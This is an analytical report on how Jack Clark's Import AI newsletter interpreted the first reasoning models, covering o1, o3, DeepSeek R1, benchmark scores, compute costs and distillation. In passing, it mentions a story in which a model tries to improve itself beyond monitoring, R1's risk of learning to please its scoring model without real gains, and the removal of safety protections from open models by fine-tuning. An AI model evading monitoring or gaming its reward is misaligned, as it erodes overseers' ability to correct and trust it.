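# How Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI read the first reasoning models, September 2024 to December 2025

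## The newsletter, its author and the arrival of o1

Import AI is a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence research by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark has written it in some form since 2016, according to *The Mind at the Frontier* (2026), a blogger's retrospective on fifty of its issues. From September 2024 to December 2025, one of its main subjects was reasoning models, which are language models that companies train to write out their working at length before they answer. Clark came to argue that this training had opened a new way to turn computing power into more capable AI, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the ability impossible to contain by releasing its R1 model, and that the safety problem was growing along with it. OpenAI launched the first of these models, o1, on 12 September 2024, but for some weeks Clark mentioned it mostly in passing.

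An issue usually has a handful of items, each on one paper or product. Clark explains what the researchers did and how well it worked, quoting generously, then adds a paragraph headed "Why this matters". His own opinions mostly appear under that heading, which makes them easier to separate from the researchers' claims. Each issue ends with a very short science-fiction story. In one from December 2024, a man loses his access to large computers after a model he trained on psychiatric interviews tries to improve itself beyond the reach of monitoring. This report uses the dates on Clark's website, which may be slightly later than first publication because he publishes on Substack first.

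Clark was a journalist before he worked in AI. According to *Jack Clark*, an old O'Reilly author profile, he covered distributed systems for The Register and AI for Bloomberg and BusinessWeek, then joined OpenAI, where he worked on policy. He later left to help found Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with those of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so he is often assessing work by a rival or by his own firm.

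He is fairly open about this. In *Import AI 391* (2024) Clark covered a paper on AI consciousness and noted in brackets that one of its authors had recently joined Anthropic. He also reported results that were bad for Anthropic. In *Import AI 388* (2024) he included a mathematics result on which the company's best-known model scored at most half as much as o1. Disclosure does less to address a broader interest, since Anthropic's business, like OpenAI's, rests on the expectation that AI will keep getting much more capable, and Clark's forecasts tend to agree with that expectation.

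### How o1 worked

Before o1, developers improved language models mainly by making pretraining runs larger. Pretraining is the first and biggest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers had found that a model's prediction errors shrink smoothly as they add parameters, text and computation, and they call such patterns scaling laws.

OpenAI added a large stage of reinforcement learning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's launch announcement, describes this training as acting on the model's chain of thought, the written working it produces on the way to an answer. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, but in broad terms, this kind of training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as contest questions. The model writes many attempts for each problem, the program scores them, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make the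 kind of working that scored well more likely. Nobody has to write out ideal solutions by hand. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through this process to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that was failing.

The announcement's most important evidence was a pair of charts. Both plot o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a fifteen-question contest for strong high-school students, against computation on a logarithmic scale. In one chart the computation goes into reinforcement learning. In the other it is test-time compute, which the model uses while it answers. Accuracy climbs steadily in both, roughly as

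accuracy ≈ a + b × log(compute)

where a and b are constants. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore costs an equal multiple of computation. If ten times the compute buys ten points, the next ten points need a hundred times the original amount. The relation can only hold over a limited range, since no model can score above 100%.

OpenAI also reported scores for the finished o1, for the weaker o1-preview that it actually released that day, and for GPT-4o, its earlier model without this training:

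| Model | AIME, one attempt | AIME, most common of 64 answers | GPQA Diamond, one attempt | GPQA Diamond, most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. Taking the most common of 64 answers is another way to use test-time compute, and it raised o1's AIME score by about nine points with 64 times the sampling. When OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per problem and used a trained scoring function to choose among them, the score rose to 93%.

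The results in programming were similar. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on code and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it had ten hours to solve six problems and could make 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile of contestants. It would have scored 156 on average if those 50 submissions had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line.

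Scaling compute at answering time was new. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, says the older scaling laws describe how to exchange training compute "for better predictions", and the new ones how to exchange compute at answering time "for better decisions". A developer could now improve results without a larger pretraining run, by training the model longer on problems or letting it work longer on each one. OpenAI said only that the constraints on this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, and that it was still investigating them.

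The essay goes further and claims that the discovery removes "one of the last hard barriers to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. Two charts of one mathematics contest are thin evidence for so broad a claim, and the method had worked best where answers are easy to check. In the table, single-attempt accuracy rises by 30 points on AIME between o1-preview and o1 but by only four on the science questions, and the science gain disappears when the answer is chosen by a vote over 64 attempts. OpenAI's human raters also preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin on mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some ordinary writing tasks.

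### Apple's altered school problems

Clark gave none of this an item in the next issues. Issue 385 may have gone out too close to the launch to include it. Issue 386 came later, since it covers Facebook's Llama 3.2 models, which appeared in late September. It also covers Google's chip-design software, a Huawei number format and a video tool that turns the contents of a picture into cake. Clark writes up product launches as well as research, so the lack of a research paper on o1 does not explain the omission. He gave no reason for it. He may have been reluctant to promote a competitor, but he printed o1's scores a fortnight later.

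Clark (2024) first discussed o1 in *Import AI 387* on 14 October, a month after the model's launch, while summarising an Apple paper called *GSM-Symbolic*. *GSM-Symbolic* tests whether language models can reason through school mathematics or have merely absorbed the questions. Contamination was a concern because GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, had been public for years. A model that saw those problems or close copies of them during pretraining could score well without being able to do the sums.

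Apple's researchers tested this in two ways. For GSM-Symbolic, they turned GSM8K questions into templates, with blanks in place of the names, family relations and numbers. A question about Sophie watching her nephew can then be about anyone watching any relative, with different numbers each time. The method of solution stays the same, so a model that has learned it should do about as well as before. For GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. A problem about how many pens are in a box might mention that three of them are blue, and a program that matches patterns without understanding the question may well subtract three.

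Every model did worse on the templated questions than on the originals. The irrelevant statements lowered performance far more, by up to 65%. The researchers took the first result as a hint of "potential data contamination" and said the second led them to "further question the reasoning abilities" of language models.

Clark drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. He noted that the scores of small open models such as Mistral-7b and Gemma2-2b fell sharply on the templated questions, while those of GPT-4o and o1-mini, a smaller version of o1-preview, fell much less. Adding irrelevant statements lowered o1-preview's score less than any other model's. He concluded that small models overfit, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill, and that larger models do so less. He called this "a very optimistic sign" that the biggest models "may really exhibit some crude reasoning".

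Apple's researchers and Clark used the same numbers to address different questions. The researchers asked whether an irrelevant remark should throw off a system that reasons, and found that it did so to every system they tested. Clark asked how the errors changed as models improved. The researchers' question is the one that counts if reasoning is something a system either has or lacks. But if reasoning comes in degrees, progress would look like shrinking errors, and people also get worse at sums when someone adds a distraction. Clark's trend still does not prove his point, because a large model could resist the changes by having absorbed many more variants of each problem, which would be a more flexible kind of memorisation.

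Clark's explanation also doesn't account for how o1 was trained. He credited the sturdier results to models being "larger and smarter", and he counted o1-mini among the large ones. But OpenAI said it had trained the o1 series in a new way, and it sold o1-mini as the small, cheap version. The model least affected by distraction had been through extensive reinforcement learning on its chains of thought. Clark did call o1-preview "reasoning-filled", but he drew the familiar lesson about scale.

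### Passing mentions, October to December

A week later, in issue 388 (21 October), Clark covered Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems from Chinese researchers. Most models scored around 30% or less, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 26.23% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 at 25.78%. The exceptions were o1-preview at 52.5% and o1-mini at 60.5%. The smaller o1 model did better, which is hard to explain by size. This time Clark attributed the o1 results to training. He added a brief forecast that new models that "wrap in RL" (reinforcement learning) would do substantially better, and wondered whether the best models would score near 70% or above 90% a year later.

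In *Import AI 389* (2024), published on 29 October, Clark wrote about software from a Huawei-led team that uses reinforcement learning to train agents to operate phones, but he did not mention o1.

Clark commented more fully on 11 November, two months after the launch, again prompted by another group's paper. Researchers from Waterloo, Warwick, Stanford and elsewhere had argued that AI systems were intelligent but not wise. By wisdom they meant the ability to handle problems that can't be solved by analysis, for example because the goals conflict or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. As a remedy they proposed metacognition, a set of skills for managing one's own thinking, such as knowing what one does not know, imagining different ways a situation could unfold, and seeking out other points of view.

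Clark asked whether this was "just LLMs [large language models] + RL". He wrote that o1, when faced with a confusing problem, would think out loud, simulate several perspectives and run its own experiments. He acknowledged that this did not cover everything on the researchers' list, but he suspected that events would soon make the paper outdated.

The comparison has some merit. OpenAI reported that o1 abandons failing approaches, which is a form of the flexibility the researchers wanted. But OpenAI had measured performance on contest mathematics, code and science questions with known answers, and higher AIME scores are weak evidence about the problems in the paper, which have no such answers. The researchers' list also included knowing when to defer to someone else's expertise, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention.

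Meanwhile Clark still explained progress elsewhere mainly by the size of training runs. In the same issue he attributed the remaining gap between Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and the leading Western models to compute. Tencent's model was trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 arithmetic operations, and many of the others with 10^25 to 10^26. A week later, in issue 392 of Import AI (2024), he covered Microsoft research showing that models which predict or imitate video-game play improve as smoothly with scale as language models do. "Maybe everything in AI exhibits a scaling law," he wrote. He did not mention OpenAI's two curves, though they would have fit naturally there, and he brought up o1 in that issue only as a comparison for a new Alibaba coding model. He did borrow the vocabulary of reasoning models in an item on household robots, where he wrote that dealing with his toddler sometimes called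 for "test time compute", by which he meant closing his eyes and reminding himself that he loved the child.

On 3 December, in issue 393 of Import AI (2024), Clark reported that DeepSeek had released R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1, and was the first company to match o1 in public. The release came less than three months after o1's. Clark added that OpenAI's models used "the same RL technique", but he could only have meant the general approach, since OpenAI had kept the details secret.

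## o3, falling benchmarks and the claim of faster progress

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. After three months of passing mentions, Clark gave reasoning models their own item in *Import AI 395* (2024), dated 23 December. He predicted that AI would progress faster in 2025 than in 2024, and said that everyone who thought scaling was "hitting a wall" was wrong.

Talk that AI progress was hitting a wall was about a month old. The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI, Google and Clark's employer, Anthropic, were all having trouble with their next models, as Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor recount in *Is AI progress slowing down?*. Simon Willison (2024) quoted Bloomberg's report that Anthropic had removed language about its Opus model from its website. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said on a podcast that he would bet on the scaling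 laws continuing but wasn't certain.

Clark based his forecast on o3, with which OpenAI had made large gains by using more test-time compute on top of already strong base models. He expected those gains to "stack on" whatever came from better pretraining, and thought developers would scale both test-time compute and pretraining in 2025. He also quoted Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher, who noted that o3 came three months after o1, whereas a new pretrained model used to take one to two years. Clark concluded that "basically no one is pricing in just how drastic the progress will be".

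Clark conceded that the wall was real in what he called a very narrow sense, because larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. He thought this mattered little once you also counted the compute a model uses after training.

The stacking step had the least evidence. *o3*, a forum post on the announcement, reports that OpenAI credited the model to further scaling of reinforcement learning, but its author didn't know whether the base model was new. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the gain came from the extra training and how much from spending longer on each answer, let alone what would happen with a bigger base model. Clark may have known more than he wrote, since Anthropic released its own reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two months later.

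### The four scores

Clark rested his case on four tests:

| Test | What it measures | o3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Difficult science questions at doctoral level | 88% | 77% for o1 |
| ARC-AGI | Visual puzzles, each with an unfamiliar rule | 75.7% or 87.5%, depending on compute | 32% for o1, 5% for GPT-4o |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with answers a program can check | 25% | 2% for the best earlier models |
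| Codeforces | Skill in programming contests, as a rating | 2727 | 175th-best competitor, by Clark's account |

Clark said o3 had "effectively broken" GPQA. This is benchmark saturation, when the leading models score so high on a test that their scores can no longer be used to distinguish them.

In ARC-AGI, a different sort of test, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but earlier language models could barely do it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Clark said o3 had done better than "MTurkers", the people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site.

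ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, called o3 a genuine breakthrough and argued that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores, and that further progress depended on new ideas. Clark, by contrast, read the same result as proof that scaling was continuing. They may only have meant different things by "scaling", since o3 combined a new training method with a great deal of compute. ARC Prize also said that passing its test did not prove general intelligence, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

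Clark had introduced FrontierMath to his readers only six weeks earlier. The research group Epoch AI had built it with 60 mathematicians, including winners of the Fields Medal, and the problems typically take an expert hours or days. Models are allowed to write and run Python code as they work. Our World in Data says a correct final answer earns one point, with no partial credit. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored about 2%. Terence Tao, one of the medallists, expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for "several years at least".

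Clark was doubtful. He listed earlier tests, including GPQA, whose makers had been shocked by how fast models improved on them, and predicted that an AI system working alone would reach 80% on FrontierMath by 2028. The jump in scores from 2% to 25% in six weeks made his prediction look cautious, which helps explain the excited tone of the o3 item.

### What the extra compute bought

ARC Prize tested o3 at two settings on 100 puzzles that it keeps off the internet. In the smaller one, o3 made 6 attempts at each puzzle and scored 75.7%. In the larger one it made 1,024 attempts, used about 172 times as much compute, and scored 87.5%. Multiplying by 172 is the same as doubling about 7.4 times, so

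(87.5 − 75.7) / log₂(172) ≈ 11.8 / 7.4 ≈ 1.6 points per doubling

At that rate, gaining the remaining 12.5 points would take nearly eight more doublings of compute, or another 230-fold increase. Two measurements can't establish a trend, and because the real curve would probably flatten near the top, this estimate is if anything too low.

o3 used 33.5 million tokens at the smaller setting and 5.7 billion at the larger. (A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word.) Both work out to roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the larger setting gave o3 more attempts at each puzzle rather than letting it think for longer in each one.

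ARC Prize now estimates that o3 cost about $26 a puzzle at the smaller setting and $4,560 at the larger. At the larger setting, o3 solved about 12 more puzzles and the full run cost about $453,000 more, or around $38,000 for each extra puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

Clark mentioned the 170-fold difference and called it perhaps the only important caveat. He worried that costs would become harder to predict. A company used to be able to estimate them from the size of the model and the length of the output, but with o3 it might find that a problem justified using far more tokens than planned. The changing estimates for o3 soon supported his concern. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that ARC Prize first put the larger setting at around $3,000 a puzzle, then raised that to possibly $30,000. The present figure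 is lower because it uses the price of a later model. OpenAI never sold the version that ARC Prize tested, so these estimates can't be checked against an actual price.

In the same issue, Clark reported a Berkeley study's estimate that data centres would use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. He added that models like o3 would need power for answering questions as well as for training.

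In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people were misreading the charts for o1 and o3 because the logarithmic axis made steeply rising costs look like healthy progress. He cited an experiment in which researchers ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best answer, which also produced fairly straight curves. Ord guessed that o1 was better than this brute-force approach, but said the published charts gave little evidence of it.

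His second complaint, which bears directly on Wei's three months, was that OpenAI had never shown o1 and o3 at the same cost. The smaller o3 setting used more than 10 times the compute of the cheapest o1 setting, and the larger used more than 1,000 times as much. Ord put the cost of a puzzle at $3,000 for o3 and $3 for an untrained person, a factor of 1,000. He estimated that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut costs about fourfold a year. At that rate the gap would take about five years to close, since four to the fifth power is 1,024. On this view, o3 was an expensive preview of what would be affordable around 2030. The date depends heavily on the rate, though. If costs fell tenfold a year, the gap would close in three years.

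I find Ord's point about cost convincing, but it leaves open how much better o3 was than o1 at a similar price.

 OpenAI's release of the model in April 2025 supplied part of the answer.

### The released o3 and the funding of FrontierMath

The o3 that OpenAI released to customers was a different model from the one in the December charts, tuned for chat and given less compute per question. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, well short of the 75.7% and 87.5% that Clark's readers had in mind. Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI trained the earlier model on 75% of the test's public training puzzles but did not train the released one on them directly.

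Even so, 53% was a real advance. ARC Prize says that systems that write a single chain of thought tend to level off at around 30%, and o3 beat that without the enormous budget. But on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, it scored under 3%. More thinking didn't reliably help. At the high setting, o3 often failed to return an answer, and on puzzles it solved at both medium and high, it used more tokens at high.

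The FrontierMath score also shrank. Mark Chen of OpenAI had said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and according to the forum post on the announcement, a single attempt scored about 7%. Epoch tested the released o3 and got around 10%, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. That is still about five times the previous best.

In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned FrontierMath's 300 core problems. OpenAI also had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50, then still in preparation, for which it would see only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known the details. In the discussion of a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by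 OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

Clark can't be blamed for leaving OpenAI's funding of the test out of his November item, since Epoch had not yet announced it. By the time he wrote about o3, the funding was public but OpenAI's access to the solutions was not, and he mentioned neither. The most striking of his four numbers came from OpenAI's own evaluation of its model on a test it owned, though this is not evidence that OpenAI cheated.

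### Uneven gains and interested forecasters

Though known as sceptics, Narayanan and colleagues, who wrote about o1 rather than o3, agreed with some of Clark's case. They thought it premature to declare the scaling of pretrained models over, because developers might still find new data or fix technical faults. They also expected test-time compute to bring rapid but uneven gains in the short term. o1 had improved a lot on mathematics and physics exams, less on biology, and hardly at all on English. They argued that a model can't work out a language's idioms by reasoning if it doesn't already know them.

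They had also found problems with agents. On their own test, in which a system must reproduce the results of research papers from the published code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38% and o1-mini 24%. They thought this was partly because nobody, as far as they knew, had yet used reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to work with tools, and they thought the problem looked fairly easy to fix.

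They most sharply criticized forecasts by people in the industry. They argued that insiders might know about unreleased models a few months early, but that this helps little with forecasts several years out, and that insiders have a commercial reason to be optimistic. TechCrunch raised the commercial motive about Clark by name in *OpenAI's o3 suggests AI models are scaling in new ways*, noting that a story of continued scaling helps Anthropic raise money, even when he is praising a competitor's model. Clark's forecast covered only the next twelve months, when inside knowledge is most useful, and was specific enough to check.

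Clark gave a counterexample in *Import AI 399*, in February 2025. He linked to a blog post by Chiraag Gohel, who had given ChatGPT and Claude a dataset whose points form a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Neither was good at noticing the gorilla. Clark wrote that these systems are sometimes "amazingly, cringe-inducingly dumb". This was one informal experiment, and Clark didn't say which versions Gohel had used. But it tested whether a model notices things it wasn't asked about, which the four benchmarks don't measure.

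### Was 2025 faster than 2024?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without that training. This looks like a clear win for Clark. His forecast, however, compared two calendar years, and Epoch's table gives a different result on that comparison:

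| End of year | Best model released so far | Index | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 12.4 |

By this count, progress was faster in 2024 than in 2025. Most of the 2024 gain came late, since the best score had risen by less than 4 points when o1-preview and o1-mini appeared in September. The switch to reasoning models then added nearly 13 points by Christmas. Clark made his forecast just after this jump, so 2025 had to beat a year that included it. The comparison between the two years is uncertain, because Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 120.8 to 130.1. The data do support the claim that progress in 2025 was about twice as fast as in the period before reasoning models.

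The index also casts doubt on the claim that progress had hit a wall. Among models without reasoning training, the best score barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose by 11 points over the next twelve months, ending with GPT-4.5. The reports of a slowdown therefore came out in the middle of a fairly good year for these models, which fits the warning from Narayanan and colleagues better than it fits the claims that such models had stopped improving.

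Other measurements also show faster progress, but they differ on when it began and how large the change was. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that this length doubled about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, compared with every 7 months in METR's original estimate. That is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a smaller acceleration of 40% on METR's measure, starting in October 2024, and one of 90% on Epoch's own index, starting in April 2024. April was five months before o1, so reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration.

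Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves fit four measures. On three of them, the best fit was two straight lines with a sudden jump between them, one for non-reasoning models and one, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch warned that the other three are weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Narayanan and colleagues had predicted similar unevenness.

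The faster pace has continued. Epoch's trend line, extended to mid-September 2026, gives about 166, the score Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### Where the tests stand now

Most of the benchmarks Clark cited as evidence have become too easy for leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that progress is outpacing the tests built to measure it. A ScienceBlog article on that report (2026) says leading models now match or exceed people on doctoral-level science questions like those in GPQA. ARC Prize has moved on to a third version of its puzzles, ARC-AGI-3.

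FrontierMath remained a hard test for AI for less than two years. Epoch had added a fourth tier of 50 exceptionally difficult problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last of them that no AI had solved, according to a Chinese news report, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. Different models may have solved some of the problems on different attempts, so this isn't quite the 80% by a single system that Clark predicted for 2028. Still, his forecast now looks too cautious, and Tao's much too cautious.

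In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes Epoch's replacement, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All of them were still unsolved in August 2026, so the old argument about who has seen the answers doesn't arise. A system has to prove or disprove each problem within a fixed budget, which also deals with Ord's complaint about comparing scores at different costs.

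High benchmark scores still don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's offices. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

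## DeepSeek R1, Chinese open models and the spread of reasoning

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the full version of R1, whose preview Clark had noted in December. It roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Nvidia's shares fell 18% on 27 January, a loss of $589 billion in market value, then rose about 9% the next day, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

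Clark's next issue, *Import AI 397*, came out on the day of the fall, under the headline "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed". He argued that most people had missed the important part of the paper. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 worked examples to turn ordinary language models into reasoning models, and anyone with R1 could now make more such examples.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. They first tried reinforcement learning alone, without showing the model any worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave credit for a correct final answer, and for keeping the working separate from the answer. The training then compared each answer with the other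 15:

advantage = (score of this answer − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Answers with a positive advantage became more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how far each update could move the model. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with right answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore depends on questions that the model can already solve some of the time.

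Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written reasoning also grew longer without instruction, and after about step 8,000 it began to use the word "wait" much more often when rechecking its steps. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* quotes the ARC Prize team's view that R1-Zero was "significantly more important than R1". R1-Zero had learned to reason at length without human examples to copy, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

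DeepSeek fixed this with a longer recipe for R1 itself:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational working.
2. It ran reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It sampled several answers per question from the resulting model, discarded the wrong and messy ones, and kept about 600,000. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
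4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning. In the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, other models also scored the answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek kept this part short because R1 could learn to please the scoring model without getting better.

The finished R1 scored slightly higher than the December version of o1 on AIME (79.8% to 79.2%) and lower on the GPQA science questions (71.5% to 75.7%).

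Clark wrote that "none of this is that complicated", though he added that it was easy only "if you have a good model to start with". The costs support both points. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the reasoning training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 covers 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so it leaves out salaries and DeepSeek's earlier experiments on other chips.

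### What the smaller models learned

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples for distillation. It fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Facebook's Llama family, with no reinforcement learning at all. Guo and colleagues reported these single-attempt scores:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 759 |
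| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 65.0% | 717 |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 60.0% | 1820 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 954 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 1189 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 1205 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 1481 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 1691 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 1633 |
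| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 |

The smallest model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but far lower on the science questions. Distillation seems to transfer a way of working through problems more readily than knowledge. The two smallest Qwen models also had an advantage because Alibaba had already specialised them for mathematics.

DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well with reinforcement learning alone as with distillation. After more than 10,000 steps, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version of the same size. Early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had produced no meaningful gain, because the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did better, but reached only 22.3%. For a developer without much computing power,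 distilling a strong model works far better than repeating its training. This supports Clark's emphasis on the samples, but weakens his remark that DeepSeek had published a way to do the reinforcement learning "on any model".

Clark also understated the size of the dataset in his item heading, where he wrote 800,000 tokens instead of 800,000 samples. The text below it correctly said samples. They averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion, which is still only about 1/3,400 of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

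### Clark's case that control had become moot

Clark argued that controlling physical inputs, above all advanced chips, was no longer enough to control AI, though much of the policy debate focused on them. If fewer than a million samples can turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, the samples themselves are valuable, and a company can leak them by letting customers read its model's chains of thought. A government that wanted control would therefore have to consider the websites that serve the models as well as the chips. OpenAI already hid o1's full chains of thought from users.

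In Clark's view, R1 made it pointless to hide chains of thought. Anyone could download the model, generate as many chains of thought as they liked, and train another model on them. "All these forms of control have become moot," he wrote, and he called the release "a one-way ratchet forward" for AI capabilities worldwide.

He was right that nobody could reverse it. Scientific American reported that by September 2025 people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, 10.9 million times. Such models also became easier to run. In *Import AI 409*, Clark described Prima.cpp, free software that splits a model across a household's devices. Its developers tested it on two laptops, a desktop and a phone, and the models it supports include a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. DeepSeek warned in its own paper that users could remove a public model's safety protections by fine-tuning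 it.

"Moot" is too strong, though. R1's chains of thought can teach another model to reason about as well as R1, but all six models that DeepSeek trained this way scored below R1 on every test in the table. A company with a better model could still hide its chains of thought, and would have more reason to do so. Clark's claim that the method works on "pretty much any LLM" also went beyond the evidence, which came from six models in two families. Later in the same item he wrote more carefully of "any other sufficiently powerful base model". That version leaves a large role for compute, since somebody has to pay for the pretraining.

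There was also a dispute over whether DeepSeek had itself copied OpenAI's work. Media reports in January suggested that OpenAI researchers thought it had, and two weeks after his R1 item Clark wrote that DeepSeek "is widely thought" to have trained partly on chains of thought from o1. He didn't explain how DeepSeek could have obtained them when OpenAI hid them. During the peer review of its paper for Nature, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model's training data included AI-generated text from the web. The revised paper says that some of those web pages held many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the method worked well enough without copying. If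 he is right, OpenAI could not have prevented R1 by hiding o1's chains of thought.

### A thousand samples

In issue 399, in February, Clark reported that the startup Prime Intellect had "proved this out" by using R1 to build SYNTHETIC-1, a free dataset of 1.4 million reasoning examples. More than half were mathematics problems, and most of the rest were programming tasks and open-ended science questions. Prime Intellect used programs to check answers where possible and language models to judge answers to the open-ended questions.

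Clark saw this as "recursive development". An open model was generating data that would help train more powerful and more widely distributed models, so he expected progress to speed up. The dataset shows how quickly outsiders could produce chains of thought once they had R1, but it doesn't show that development had become recursive. That would require a model trained on such data to surpass R1 and then produce better data.

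The same issue covered s1, a model from researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Contextual AI. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 examples, which took about seven hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Most of the effort went into choosing the examples. The researchers collected 59,029 questions and obtained a chain of thought for each from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. They dropped every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could answer, which left about 24,000, then picked 1,000 across many subjects, favouring those with longer chains of thought. Choosing at random, only for variety or only for length gave worse results.

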